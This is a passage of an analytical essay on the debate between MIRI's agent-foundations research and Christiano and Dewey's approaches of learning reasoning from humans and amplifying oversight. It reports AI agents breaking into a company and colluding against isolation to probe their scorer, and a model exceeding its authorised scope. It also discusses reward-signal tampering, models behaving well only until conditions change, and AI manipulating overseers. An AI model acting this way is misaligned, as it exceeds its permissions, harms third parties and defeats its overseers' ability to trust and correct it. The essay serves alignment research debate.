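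Some commenters objected to the choice of judges. One, who had been a machine learning researcher for four years, wrote that the field's response to MIRI was not very informative because people weren't paying attention to the work. Another noted that all four technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured a machine learning approach to alignment. Two of the four worked at OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy did not seem to have consulted HRAD researchers in the same way when it considered a grant to OpenAI.

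A commenter critical of deep learning defended the OpenAI grant and could think of nobody outside MIRI who knew its work better than Christiano. Someone replied with the names of Abram Demski, Stuart Armstrong, Vadim Kosoy and several others who had been active on MIRI's research forum. Some had since joined MIRI, which illustrates how hard it is to find independent judges. People who understand an unusual research programme well have often chosen to work on it, and others may not understand it well. Open Philanthropy noticed a milder version of this among its advisers, where Christiano had thought about the relevant questions the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

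Open Philanthropy (2017) then granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because one new reviewer, an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in safety, had written a very positive review of logical induction. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical that the research was valuable, but it now saw a much more robust case that MIRI's work had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable.

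This history is evidence that people found alignment proposals hard to judge in 2016 and 2017, but it is weaker evidence that the difficulty came from lacking a theory of good reasoning. If people need such a theory to judge proposals, they also need it to judge HRAD, which is itself a proposal, and MIRI had to choose its research problems before the theory existed. Soares admitted that the choice was largely a matter of mathematical intuition, and he hoped that people could judge such intuitions more objectively as MIRI built up a record of successes and failures in solving problems. That is a sensible way to judge a research programme, and it doesn't require the finished theory.

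### Scrutiny and concreteness

Dewey preferred Christiano's plan, in which people train a system to reason in ways they demonstrate or approve. Wei Dai, who wrote often about both programmes, worried that Christiano's plan looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much online discussion. He considered Christiano's approach one of the most promising, but thought it was too early to value MIRI's work less because of it.

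Dai also worried about criticism that people had thought of but never written down. Each reader might find a different objection, decide that it wasn't so bad, and never learn about the rest. Suppose ten readers each notice a different flaw that has a 10 per cent chance of being fatal. Each reader thinks the plan has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, but if the flaws are independent, its chance of surviving all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent.

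Christiano agreed that scrutiny mattered, but replied that his plan was easier to criticise because it was more concrete. He was already writing pseudocode and code. He expected MIRI's approach to run into many of the same problems once someone filled in the details. Solomonoff induction, for example, has reliability problems similar to those of machine learning. He also thought Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, had escaped some of the criticisms made of Christiano's own definitions only because it was vague.

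Dai answered that people had criticised the idea for exactly that vagueness, so MIRI had not been spared criticism. He also thought the problems of Solomonoff induction suggested that it was the wrong ideal and that researchers should look for a better one, whereas Christiano thought the most promising repairs would work for both approaches. If Christiano was right, researchers could make progress on the shared problems without first deciding whose programme was better.

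Dewey thought the gap in maturity was smaller between the reasons for believing in each approach. He had found it much harder to understand any detailed case for HRAD than to understand why Christiano was hopeful. Dai suspected that Christiano's case seemed easy to understand because few people had questioned its details. For instance, if the human overseer disapproved of a dangerous technique that rival developers were willing to use, supporters of the plan would have to explain how an AI that avoided it could keep up, which would complicate their case. A commenter who had followed MIRI since 2011 disagreed with Dai's explanation, saying they had thought of most of the objections to MIRI's arguments on their own.

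More scrutiny followed in 2018, when Yudkowsky published *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a long critique that includes Christiano's replies. It casts doubt on the claim of concreteness. Yudkowsky saw "a lot of free variables" in what Christiano might have in mind. When Yudkowsky raised an objection, Christiano would sometimes answer part of it in a way that Yudkowsky thought made other difficulties worse. Code for one part of a plan doesn't prevent this, because the promised safety may depend on parts that nobody has specified yet.

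The number of known flaws is a poor way to compare two proposals, since it depends on how many people have examined each one and how much detail there is to examine. It would be fairer for each side to state its plan in similar detail and for critics to then try to break both. People could do this without a theory of good reasoning, but they would need one if the two sides could not agree on whether a flaw was real, for example whether an ideal of induction is broken or only needs a repair.

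### Checking alignment work and producing it

Five years after the exchange with Dewey, the debate had shifted to proposals that an AI might write. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that people cannot tell by inspecting an AGI's output whether its consequences will be good, because the output affects the world through processes they only partly understand. He denied that any output could be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check first. One of his examples was a set of instructions for building molecular machinery. It would run to megabytes and place trillions of atoms, and no human could work out what all the atoms were for.

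Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, took Yudkowsky to be saying that people could not verify contributions to alignment research, and called this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thought it conflicted with experience in almost every area of research and development, where "verification is much, much easier than generation". For example, people who could not have designed a better engine can still measure how much fuel it uses.

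The comparison works best when a solution comes with its own evidence. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 is correct. An alignment proposal usually comes with a much broader claim, that a system built in a certain way will not do anything catastrophic in any situation it meets. Confirming this means ruling out every kind of failure, including ones nobody has imagined. Engineers can run the new engine and build another if it breaks, but a catastrophic AGI failure may leave no chance to try again.

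Christiano conceded part of this. He wrote that people usually settle disputes about methods by seeing what works, but that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Commercial failure therefore won't force them to solve it in time, and on some of the highest-level questions people will be "unusually reliant on careful reasoning rather than empirical feedback loops". He also listed cases in which checking fails. An AI might tamper with sensors by exploiting facts completely unfamiliar to people, who would not recognise the tampering however long they studied its proposed actions. People might also be unable to recognise any consequences of some bad actions for many years.

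But he thought developers could learn a lot from earlier experiments, even if they had to get alignment right on the first critical try. Researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures. They also had standards for understanding networks, though they could not yet meet them. Developers should seriously doubt a proposal that fails those standards and have at least somewhat more confidence in one that meets them.

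Checking a single objection to a proposal is also easier than confirming that no sound objection exists. Christiano thought developers could search for an AI that "raises compelling objections to other AI systems' proposals". People would then decide whether each objection is sound. The method still depends on some AI finding any fatal flaw and on people recognising it. Yudkowsky expected that systems powerful enough to matter would also be very good at manipulating people. Christiano replied that systems trained mainly for research could well become superhuman at research before they became superhuman at persuasion.

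Rejecting a proposal can be as hard as accepting it. Yudkowsky often objected to a particular way of carrying out a research idea, and Christiano pointed out that future researchers would be free to choose a better one. To dismiss the whole idea, a critic has to argue that no version of it will work. Christiano applied the same point to MIRI's failure to find a "coherent formula for corrigibility", meaning a formal account of an agent that accepts correction. He thought this failure was not much evidence that such an agent is impossible, because society had put so little effort into the problem.

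Neither side's case in this dispute depended on whether anyone had a theory of good reasoning. Such a theory might help people assess a long argument for a proposal by showing where its claims are stated more confidently than the evidence warrants, but they would not learn from it what the molecular machines will do.

### Proposals from AI systems

Christiano expected AI to generate ideas for alignment, find problems with them and suggest changes well before it could double the pace of AI research. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to do alignment research well enough to make a real difference would already be dangerous. If he is right, people would have to judge proposals from an AI they have no reason to trust.

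In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated empirical alignment research, which people can check partly by running experiments, from conceptual research, where they mostly have to evaluate arguments. He expected conceptual research to be harder to evaluate. He also distinguished between judging a piece of work directly and judging the process that produced it. People judge human researchers' work in both ways, by reading the paper and by considering whether its author is competent and honest.

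If developers can't follow a proposal well enough to assess it directly, they need grounds for trusting the AI that wrote it. They might have those grounds only if they can judge its thinking, which brings back the argument's first conclusion. Carlsmith's essay reports no experiment, so how large the difficulty is remains an open question.

Experts can sometimes judge research without trusting its author. Suppose an AI agent receives a research question whose answer a group of scientists has already found but not yet published. The agent writes working code, runs its experiments and submits a paper, and the scientists have to decide whether to accept its conclusions.

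Working code is a fairly measurable target. Deciding whether to believe the finished research takes judgement, but these judges have already worked on the same question and can compare the agent's results with their own, so they could reject a bad paper without a theory of good reasoning. In audits of models with planted faults, researchers have an even better standard because they know the right answer. Nobody has either advantage when an AI proposes a way to align systems much more capable than any yet built.

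## How prosaic researchers answered

Dewey's preferred alternative is meant to ensure that people never have to judge a far more capable system unaided. Each system they had come to trust would help them oversee the next one. In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*, Dewey called this "learning to reason from humans". He based it heavily on Christiano's writing, but was describing a broader family of methods and did not claim to speak for Christiano.

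### Steps that people endorse

Most AI systems learn how to make decisions as a by-product of training for something else, such as a high reward. Dewey wanted people to train the reasoning directly. Suppose a town has to decide whether to approve a dam. A system trained only on results would recommend yes or no and receive a score. The kind of system Dewey wanted would work through the question in steps. It might look up the rainfall record, find that it covers only thirty years, and check which farms would flood in a wetter decade. People would demonstrate how they reason about such questions, or approve some of the system's steps, and training would make approved steps more likely.

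A very harmful decision would then have to result from a series of steps that people endorse. Dewey also thought such a system would not search for bizarre solutions that satisfy a goal to the letter, unless human reasoning supported searching for them.

Dewey also wanted the system to consult people more and act more cautiously when it faced an unfamiliar situation, doubted that people would approve of its reasoning, could not predict the consequences well, or risked doing a lot of harm.

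Taylor's sixteenth intuition is that a system that learns reliably could take over a large share of human work while people check only a small share of its decisions. Her clearest demonstration, which she called impractical, was "KWIK" learning, short for "knows what it knows". In a simple version, the system starts with N candidate rules, one of which is right. It acts when all the remaining rules give the same answer, and otherwise asks a person and discards every rule that gave the wrong answer. Each question removes at least one rule, so the system asks at most N − 1 questions, however many decisions it makes. With 1,000 rules and ten million decisions, people would answer at most 999 questions, or about one for every 10,000 decisions, and the system would never act wrongly. This guarantee requires the right rule to be on the list, and for a question like the dam, nobody could write a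 list that is sure to contain it.

People can take their time if a system consults them this rarely. Taylor gave the example of a person who spends a day on a decision that the system makes in a second.

### Overseers that grow with the system

A day may still be too short for one person to judge a hard question. Christiano's answer, "capability amplification", breaks the question into parts small enough for people to handle. For the dam, one person could estimate how far the river would rise, another could check the first person's sources, and a third could combine the answers. Wei Dai described the idea as starting with a human who has only a short time to think, making copies of that human, and organising how the copies work together.

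Machines then take over the copies' work. Christiano wrote in the comments under Dewey's assessment that a person can spend an hour on a task and train an AI to do it in milliseconds. If the AI takes 36 milliseconds, it can do 100,000 such tasks in an hour, so it can spend an hour on a much harder question and train a successor to answer it in milliseconds too. Christiano hoped for a sequence of "nice AI's, each significantly smarter than the last", which would still reason in ways people would endorse if they knew more and thought faster.

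Taylor's seventeenth intuition is that the plan is much more powerful than it first sounds, because an overseer can use earlier AI systems to evaluate a decision. Christiano had developed the idea into a scheme called ALBA. According to Taylor, nobody had yet found a fundamental obstacle to solving any of ALBA's subproblems, and there was an argument that solving them all would be enough to create an aligned learning system.

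MIRI was looking for general grounds on which an agent could justify trusting a smarter successor. Christiano's scheme would make such a justification less important if people can check the successor's work piece by piece with its predecessor's help.

### Approval in place of a theory

Premise 4 of MIRI's argument was that people have to know what sound reasoning consists of before they can judge a system's reasoning from inside. Under Dewey's plan, they only have to recognise good steps when they see them, much as a native speaker can reject an ungrammatical sentence without knowing which rule it breaks.

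They can base their approval on the parts of logic and probability that people already know how to formalise, and on the rules of thumb and sanity checks that people use while unsure which theory of knowledge or decision is correct. Dewey thought this would make the plan cope better with unanticipated problems than HRAD, which relies on researchers to notice and formally solve every critical problem of reasoning before they build the system.

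Approval is an imperfect standard, though, because a system trained on it can inherit any mistake that its reviewers can't see. The spam filter, for example, counts "free" and "prize" as separate evidence when the two words always appear together. A reviewer who knows no probability theory would probably approve both steps, since each word does suggest spam, but the filter then gives a 94 per cent probability of spam when the right figure is 80.

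Christiano thought a system could be less exact, at least about what people want. In a passage that Dewey quotes, he pointed out that even a system with a very vague understanding of humans could guess that users would not approve of an AI killing them. He imagined the right interpretation of human preferences at the centre of a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviour. A system that lands anywhere in the crater will ask people what to do and won't manipulate them, and their answers will eventually bring it to the centre. If each round of questions halved the system's error, ten rounds would leave about a thousandth of it. Outside the crater, the system might stop asking or influence the answers, and then nothing would correct the error.

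On this picture, builders do not have to specify human values precisely, but they must land inside the crater. Christiano thought they would more likely miss because of a flaw in the underlying framework than because of a poor model of what people want. Dewey gave a similar answer when a commenter asked whether a powerful AI would understand human preferences by default. He thought this extremely likely, and saw the main difficulties as getting the AI to act on those preferences and making the learning reliable, since unreliable learning could do much more harm here than in other tasks.

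Dewey's safety argument also applies only once people are confident that the system is learning to reason in ways they approve of. A system could display approved steps but reach its decisions in some other way, and the reasoning that today's models write sometimes misleads readers about what caused their behaviour. Human approval may give developers a standard of good reasoning without a theory, but they still need a way to check whether the system follows that standard.

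### Why Christiano expected a solution

Taylor's other intuitions explain why Christiano thought such a plan was worth trying. The eleventh is that almost every technical problem either has a manageable solution or is impossible for a good reason. In her example from statistics, researchers can prove useful guarantees about a predictor that will face the same kinds of input it trained on. They can't prove such guarantees if the new inputs are recognisably different, because two models can agree on all the training data and disagree about everything else. For example, the two predictors of primes agree up to 10^10 and differ after that.

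According to the twelfth intuition, researchers should therefore alternate between proposing obvious solutions and looking for reasons why whole classes of solution must fail. If they found a clear obstruction, they would know which weaker goal to aim for, and it would help them convince others that developers need to coordinate. Taylor thought Christiano's research looked optimistic partly because he was following this strategy, so his ambitious goals are weaker evidence of his confidence than they seem.

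The thirteenth intuition is that safety researchers should first look for a way to turn any technique that others invent into an equally powerful aligned one. This is because safety researchers are a small fraction of AI researchers and are unlikely to invent the most powerful techniques themselves. This fits with the fifteenth intuition, which favours work on AI technology that people can already foresee.

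The fourteenth intuition bears most directly on HRAD. Christiano wanted AI systems to pursue people's "narrow" values, roughly their more immediate aims, and leave people free to work out their deeper values later. People may not yet have a consistent decision theory, so an AI might help them without one. Taylor expected narrow values to avoid the problems of decision theory, but she noted that MIRI found the idea vague and suspected that making it precise would bring back the old confusions.

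Taylor called a task a learning problem if people could score an answer with less than about two weeks' labour. Judging whether a dam will have been a good idea in fifty years is not a learning problem. Both camps share the tenth intuition, that simple rules of reasoning carry over from problems people can score to problems they can't, as when astronomers apply rules learned on Earth to distant galaxies.

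Taylor listed this as one of MIRI's intuitions, but Christiano mostly agreed with it and favoured theoretical work on it, though of a different kind from MIRI's. The danger is that a brute-force search for systems that reason well might produce a misaligned system that has these rules, and an aligned competitor would then need its own way of acquiring them. Taylor suggested that theorists might design a safe but impractically slow algorithm for finding such rules, which something like ALBA could then turn into a fast, competitive system. Under this proposal, learning from humans would still need some theory.

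Christiano was still optimistic in August 2019, when the research group AI Impacts interviewed him. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he gave at least a one-in-three chance that people would solve AI safety on paper in advance. He said that most clean algorithmic problems, if they are possible at all, can be solved with a year, ten years or a hundred years of effort.

Christiano also answered the evolutionary analogy that Soares had used to show how a trained system could end up with the wrong goal. He thought people could deliberately breed animals that were somewhat smarter than humans and also friendly and docile. This is a fair reply to any suggestion that selection must produce bad goals, because natural selection was not aimed at producing good ones. But breeders judge animals by their behaviour, so the reply leaves open how the animals would behave in a completely new situation.

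Dai doubted the intuition about obstructions. He thought efficient, aligned systems almost certainly exist among all possible designs, so nobody is likely to prove that building one is impossible. Building one might still take far longer than building an unaligned system, for many messy reasons. Researchers could then fail without first finding a clear obstruction.

### Dewey's odds

Dewey's assessment contains four probabilities, and they are easy to misread without their conditions:

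- About 25 per cent that HRAD will apply to advanced AI systems. His doubts about axiomatic descriptions account for this low figure.
- About 20 per cent that HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned systems around the time advanced AI becomes possible, if HRAD had reached a high level of maturity and researchers had done relatively little other alignment work.
- About 10 per cent for the same thing once he took other alignment research into account. He thought this was the figure that should guide decisions.
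- About 75 per cent that other research, especially learning to reason from humans, looks more promising than HRAD.

He put question marks after the first and last figures. If HRAD can help only where it applies, the first two figures imply that he expected mature HRAD to be quite useful in about four out of five cases where it applied. The fall from 20 to 10 per cent implies that he expected other research to make HRAD unnecessary in about half the cases where it would otherwise have helped. The last figure, 75 per cent, compares two programmes. It does not measure the chance that learning from humans will produce a safe system, since the better of two approaches can still fail.

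Dewey had three reasons for not going higher than 75. A system far more powerful than a person might be much harder to align if its rules of reasoning were learned rather than formally specified. Some parts of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty, might be necessary for reliability, though he thought this unlikely. And his arguments were loose, with little work behind them. He said that if researchers found serious problems with learning from humans, he would become more pessimistic about technical alignment work in general and more optimistic about HRAD.

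Even at 10 per cent, he was keen to fund some HRAD, partly because other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it. One reader thought this too modest and argued that as many people as possible should work on a topic with a 10 per cent chance of being decisive.

### The same problems in idealised induction

Christiano argued that Solomonoff induction has the same reliability problems as machine learning, and he said the same of MIRI's logical inductors. This gave him another reason to put HRAD's topics second.

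Suppose two programs have predicted every bit of a long stream correctly. The second is 10 bits longer because it contains an extra instruction to start predicting something different tomorrow. Solomonoff's reasoner gives it 2^(−10), or about a thousandth, of the first program's weight. Seeing more of the stream before tomorrow doesn't change that ratio, because both programs fit all of it. A thousandth may be tolerable for a weather forecast, but not for a decision that could end in catastrophe. The total weight on such a change is larger if the instruction is shorter or if many programs contain similar ones. Developers have a similar doubt about a neural network that has behaved well throughout training.

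Christiano thought the two programmes also shared possible remedies. Theoretical researchers might find a way to look inside opaque hypotheses, or identify what makes a hypothesis fail catastrophically in new conditions and exclude all hypotheses of that kind. Machine learning researchers might use adversarial training, searching for inputs that make a system fail and training it on them. They might also train several systems and let them act only when all agree, as in the KWIK example. He expected each programme's remedies to be useful to the other, and concluded that researchers should work on these common difficulties before decision theory, self-reference or logical uncertainty.

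If Christiano is right, MIRI had the wrong priorities, but its argument about judgement still holds. A researcher who manages to look inside a hypothesis, whether a program in Solomonoff's mixture or a trained network, has to know what a bad one looks like.

He also claimed that MIRI's problem is formally harder than amplification. MIRI wanted to break thinking down into steps that a computer can carry out, while amplification needs only steps that a person can carry out, and people can do everything a transistor can. A full solution to MIRI's problem would therefore solve amplification too, but not the other way round. However, MIRI's researchers would have more reason to trust their breakdown of thinking, because they would have worked out every response in advance.

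Dai was not convinced by the first half of this. A solution to MIRI's problem might say that an agent should search its options for the one that scores highest by its goals. A person with an hour to spend on a small part of a question does not have goals in that form, so they could not follow the instruction.

### Rivals and amplified errors

Dai's main objection was that an overseen AI might not keep up with rivals whose developers allow dangerous techniques. He also expected aligned systems to cost more to design, maintain and secure. Human values are complicated, and an AI with a human controller at its core has more to defend than one with a simple goal. He thought HRAD at least might draw the whole field away from opaque designs.

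Another commenter thought both approaches were very unlikely to achieve this. MIRI seemed to hope that fundamental insights would produce better AI, as Judea Pearl's work on causation had improved on earlier methods, while Christiano hoped that making AI safe would barely reduce its performance. The commenter expected the loss in performance to remain very large, in which case a safe project could compete only by starting well ahead. Christiano answered that he preferred to match the performance of unaligned AI but that his approach did not require it, and that a fair comparison would set both programmes the same goal. According to AI Impacts, MIRI was more willing than Christiano to settle for an AI with very narrow capabilities.

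A second worry is that human reasoning may not stay safe when machines amplify it. The machine learning researcher who commented under Dewey's assessment suggested that people may be relatively safe only because they have limited computing power and data, rather than because of how they reason. The commenter also suspected that errors would compound as each system trained the next. If each generation had a 98 per cent chance of preserving what people care about, and failures were never repaired, the chance of preserving it through twenty generations would be 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent. If Christiano is right about the crater, this calculation is too pessimistic, because later generations could correct small errors, though not an error large enough to leave the crater.

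Small errors may also matter in a way that checking can't reveal. One participant in the discussion of Taylor's first post argued that people with only a day to think would arrive at different values from people with ten years, rather than just being worse at working out the same ones. If so, a system built from many short pieces of human thought might faithfully carry out values that nobody would hold on reflection.

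Christiano has since named two main ways in which supervision could fail. The overseers' evaluations might not be good enough, or the system might behave well only to earn a high reward, then pursue its own long-term aims when conditions change. AI assistants help with the first problem. A critic doubted that assistants could do this, arguing that developers cannot safely train them on examples as complex and dangerous as the plans they will eventually evaluate. Christiano asked why the AI that writes the plans should generalise to such cases if the AI that checks them cannot. That is a good question, but it does not address the second problem, since both AIs could generalise well and still have the wrong aims.

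### Whether the easy approaches had failed

In a reply to a commenter, Bensinger denied that MIRI was aiming for near-zero risk. The commenter had suggested that people might not be excited about learning from humans if they wanted either near-zero risk or an AI that could help create an optimal world. Bensinger did not think either goal explained why MIRI's staff expected the approach to fall short, and he quoted Christiano's description of the disagreement. Christiano thought MIRI considered his problem impossible rather than too easy to bother with. He put the chance that his overall approach could work at "something like 50-50", while MIRI's answer was "obviously not".

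Christiano wanted researchers to try the easy approaches extensively before anyone rallied them behind a very hard one. He took MIRI's position to be that complicated and subtle evidence had "basically ruled out the easy approaches".

Bensinger accepted most of this but corrected the last part on Soares's behalf. He said Soares disagreed about which approaches looked easy, and would not have said that MIRI had ruled out all the easy-looking ones. Bensinger thought an average game theorist would find an agent with a defined objective much less strange than a chain of AI systems that train ever smarter successors. Soares was sceptical of subtle arguments that the chain might turn out to be easy anyway.

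The correction makes MIRI's position more modest but leaves MIRI without a published refutation of Christiano's plan. Christiano made a related complaint in 2019. MIRI's researchers felt that people already knew alignment was hard, so they saw their failure to convince others as a reason for despair. Christiano wasn't convinced himself, so he wasn't surprised that others weren't. He expected that if the problem really was so hard, better evidence would appear and make people less willing to build dangerous systems.

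MIRI maintained its position in its 2024 strategy update, writing that most of the field was working on topics unrelated to the core difficulties or was assuming those difficulties away. Five years earlier, AI Impacts had recorded that Christiano was "not yet convinced there is a deep core difficulty".

### Early failures and the 2026 incidents

Dewey expected some informative failures to come early, which also gave him a fallback in case he was wrong about HRAD. He thought researchers who cared about aligning advanced AI would notice if HRAD could have helped. He admitted that the failures might be too rare, come too late, or not be clearly enough connected to HRAD.

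Another commenter pointed out that this depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is gradual, developers can test widely and try several approaches, but after a sudden jump they may have only one chance and need to get the fundamentals right.

By 2026 the expectation could be tested, though not on Dewey's plan in its pure form. Companies had widely adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's responses and training makes highly ranked ones more likely. TIME named Christiano as one of the method's principal architects. Ranking a response is easier than approving each step of the reasoning behind it, so a failure in a system trained this way does not show that Dewey's method would have failed.

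The clearest failure is the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined in, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from one another. It thought the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, not to steal the answers.

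This partly supports Dewey's expectation. The failure came before any irreversible catastrophe and was too conspicuous to miss. But it didn't come early enough to be harmless, because the agents could already break into a real company. People also noticed what the agents had done before they knew whose agents they were.

The attack also provides some of the evidence that Christiano said in 2019 would change his mind, namely how models behave in new conditions and how well simple oversight works. It gives little reason for optimism about either. The attack differs from the case he described most vividly, in which an AI is nice to people now so that it can betray them later. Dewey, too, had been fairly sure that failures of that kind would not appear in earlier systems, so catching this attack is little evidence about them.

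Testing worked better in September. Reuters (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope its operators had authorised. OpenAI found this fault before the public could use the model. The episode also looks like the start of a failure that Soares had called one of the two most likely for a careful team, in which the team can easily tell that its system is misaligned but can't align it in a reasonable time. OpenAI's next attempts will show whether it can fix the fault in a reasonable time.

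The broader record is mixed. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developer's specification, but that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. Richard Ngo is more critical in his August 2026 essay *What just happened?*, arguing that "pragmatic alignment" helped the three leading companies push towards AGI in the name of safety. Dewey had hoped that having more researchers who cared about alignment would lead to a better response to early failures. If Ngo is right, some of those researchers also shortened the time available to respond.

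The last part of Dewey's expectation, that researchers would recognise when a failure called for HRAD, has the least support. METR explained the Hugging Face attack by what the agents were trying to find out. OpenAI contained the agents and, according to Axios, later paused some of its training for two weeks. In these responses, neither organisation attributed the failure to a missing theory of reasoning.

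Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 that an agent trained to maximise reward would try to control the signal that delivers it. Agents that break into a company to learn about their scorer are uncomfortably close to that, so someone could still argue for a connection between the attack and the need for a theory. But Soares and Fallenstein reached their warning by thinking about AIXI's incentives, without the theory that MIRI was still looking for, and Christiano's camp shared the general fear. The attack shows that the warning was worth taking seriously, but not whether a finished theory would have helped OpenAI prevent the attack.

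## Whether such a theory exists and would reach learned systems

As of July 2026, nobody had written a finished theory of good reasoning. Some researchers doubt that anyone can, since reasoning may be too messy to summarise. Others think such a theory may exist but expect it to be of little use for understanding neural networks.

### A simple core or a mass of detail

Taylor wrote that the main hope behind HRAD is that good reasoning has a simple core that theorists can discover. In the comments, she and Soares discussed this core in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A million digits of π look random but have low complexity, because a short program can print them all. If good reasoning also has low complexity, people could state its principles briefly, even if the systems that follow them are complicated.

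Soares denied that his case depended on capable AI needing this core. When Taylor asked whether the core must at least appear somewhere in any highly capable system, Soares found that fairly plausible for designs within human reach, but he wasn't very confident and said his argument didn't depend on that either. He had accepted that people could build capable systems without understanding good reasoning, so the success of deep learning is only indirect evidence against him.

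By contrast, the last of Taylor's eighteen intuitions is that reasoning may be like biology. Biology has a few large-scale features that people can state simply, such as evolution, but simple rules capture little of the rest. She noted that AI researchers had often tried to work out an idealised version of how people do something and then formalise it, which did not always lead to the most capable systems. Deep learning's success suggested to her that learning is usually the best way for AI systems to acquire good rules of reasoning.

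That is good evidence about how to build a capable system, but weaker evidence about whether its reasoning has a simple description. For example, a network that has learned to play noughts and crosses perfectly contains no code for minimax, yet minimax explains why each of its moves is good.

In 2018 Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gave the name "realism about rationality" to a mindset he was sceptical of. He explained it by contrasting momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define an object's momentum exactly, as its mass times its velocity, and prove things about it. Fitness is just as central to biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an animal's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because the equation would have to describe practically everything about the animal's body, genes and surroundings. A realist about rationality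 expects intelligence to resemble momentum, and so finds it natural to think there is an ideal decision theory, or a simple and powerful framework for intelligence in general.

Ngo expected intelligence to be more like fitness, because it is messy in humans, animals and neural networks. He admitted that people reason well about many things they did not evolve to handle, which might suggest a general principle. But animals can also thrive in new habitats, and that does not make fitness easy to formalise.

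One critic replied that biologists do study fitness mathematically, and that real organisms resist simple equations only because each is a rather arbitrary product of its history. Abram Demski's example was kin selection, the theory of why animals help their relatives. In its simplest form, a tendency to help spreads when

rB > C

where r measures how closely the two animals are related, B is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and C is the number the helper gives up. For full siblings r is 1/2, so giving up one offspring pays only if the sibling gains more than two. Biologists can use this rule without an equation for the fitness of any actual animal.

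A commenter raised a different worry after noticing that better algorithms tend to be more complicated. The usual way to multiply two n × n tables of numbers takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to 1,024 × 1,024 tables takes 7^10 multiplications, about 282 million, while the usual method takes 8^10, about 1.07 billion. But Strassen's method is harder to follow, and the methods that beat it on very large tables are far more complicated. If reasoning is similar, the best reasoners may be the hardest to describe.

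Someone answered that a simple general procedure might discover the complicated methods. That would preserve the idea of a simple core but somewhat weaken MIRI's argument. Natural selection is also a simple procedure, and a person who understands it perfectly still can't say how an owl's brain works. In Taylor's terms, the designers would understand the top level but would still have to work out the subsystems.

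Demski told Ngo that he did not need realism about rationality. He did not think there was a true rationality or a true decision theory, and he suspected that becoming a firm anti-realist would hardly change his view of MIRI's research. He was content to treat rationality as the same kind of concept as fitness, because fitness is supported by the theory of evolution. He thought engineers might well build capable AI blindly, but would need a better understanding to align it with high confidence.

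### Dewey's four doubts

Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* gives four reasons to doubt that a theory of good reasoning, if one exists, would apply to advanced AI.

He had found no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in it, or design a system to avoid one. The obvious candidates were AIXI and Solomonoff induction. Two very accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought inspiration made a much weaker case than the one MIRI was making. He acknowledged that people might not have tried hard enough.

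He also thought it would be extremely difficult to relate the leading systems of 2017 to such a description. Researchers who had tried had generally learned less about their systems than others had learned from experiments and other kinds of theory.

Dewey had gathered no evidence on how demanding it would be to approximate an axiomatic ideal in a practical system. This question matters mainly to someone who wants a machine to implement the theory.

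His last doubt is more damaging to the argument about judgement. The concepts that HRAD researchers choose may not be the ones that best describe an early advanced system. In principle, someone could describe a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but they might learn nothing useful from that description about how the network works or might fail.

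Much of Dewey's 25 per cent chance that HRAD would apply came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the machine learning of his day. The most capable systems of 2026 are still neural networks trained by gradient descent, so by his reasoning the figure should now be lower. He also said the figure would rise if some of HRAD's early results applied to current systems, as he thought they should if HRAD were going to apply to advanced ones. He thought attempts to apply them would be very informative.

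### How far a theory can carry

Rohin Shah, who summarised alignment research in a regular newsletter, explained why a theory might be true and still not help. He argued that people build complicated things in layers, and that a good layer lets the people working above it ignore what is underneath. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can rely on getting the sum, whereas a C programmer has to remember that a large sum may not fit in the space reserved for it. Nobody could explain a search engine in terms of logic gates alone, but engineers could build one on top of them because the gates behave almost exactly as expected.

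Small errors add up quickly in such a tower. If each layer has a 90 per cent chance of behaving as the next one assumes, and failures are independent, five layers have only a 59 per cent chance of all working together. If each layer's chance is 99.99 per cent, the combined chance is 99.95 per cent.

An imprecise theory can still support conclusions that follow from it in one step. For example, anyone who understands natural selection can see why overusing antibiotics leads to resistant bacteria. Shah expected theories of rationality to be similarly imprecise, but MIRI's work was at least two steps from its goal, because it would have to influence machine learning research, and that research would then have to produce a safe AGI.

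He compared MIRI to biologists who want to know what makes animals fit in general. He found that question fascinating, but thought that someone who needs to know how antidepressants work should study what happens when an animal takes one. Karvonen and colleagues did much the same with Google's Gemma when they renamed two inputs to see whether its mistake would disappear. The comparison is less convincing where the trial would be dangerous or the animal might behave differently because it is in a laboratory.

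Demski thought people could reach high confidence without a precise model of everything. Security experts seldom have exact models of attackers. They look for a security argument that depends on only a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. Shah answered that the assumptions would have to be about the system engineers actually build, and that a theory of rationality was too far from such a system for anyone to be confident in those assumptions.

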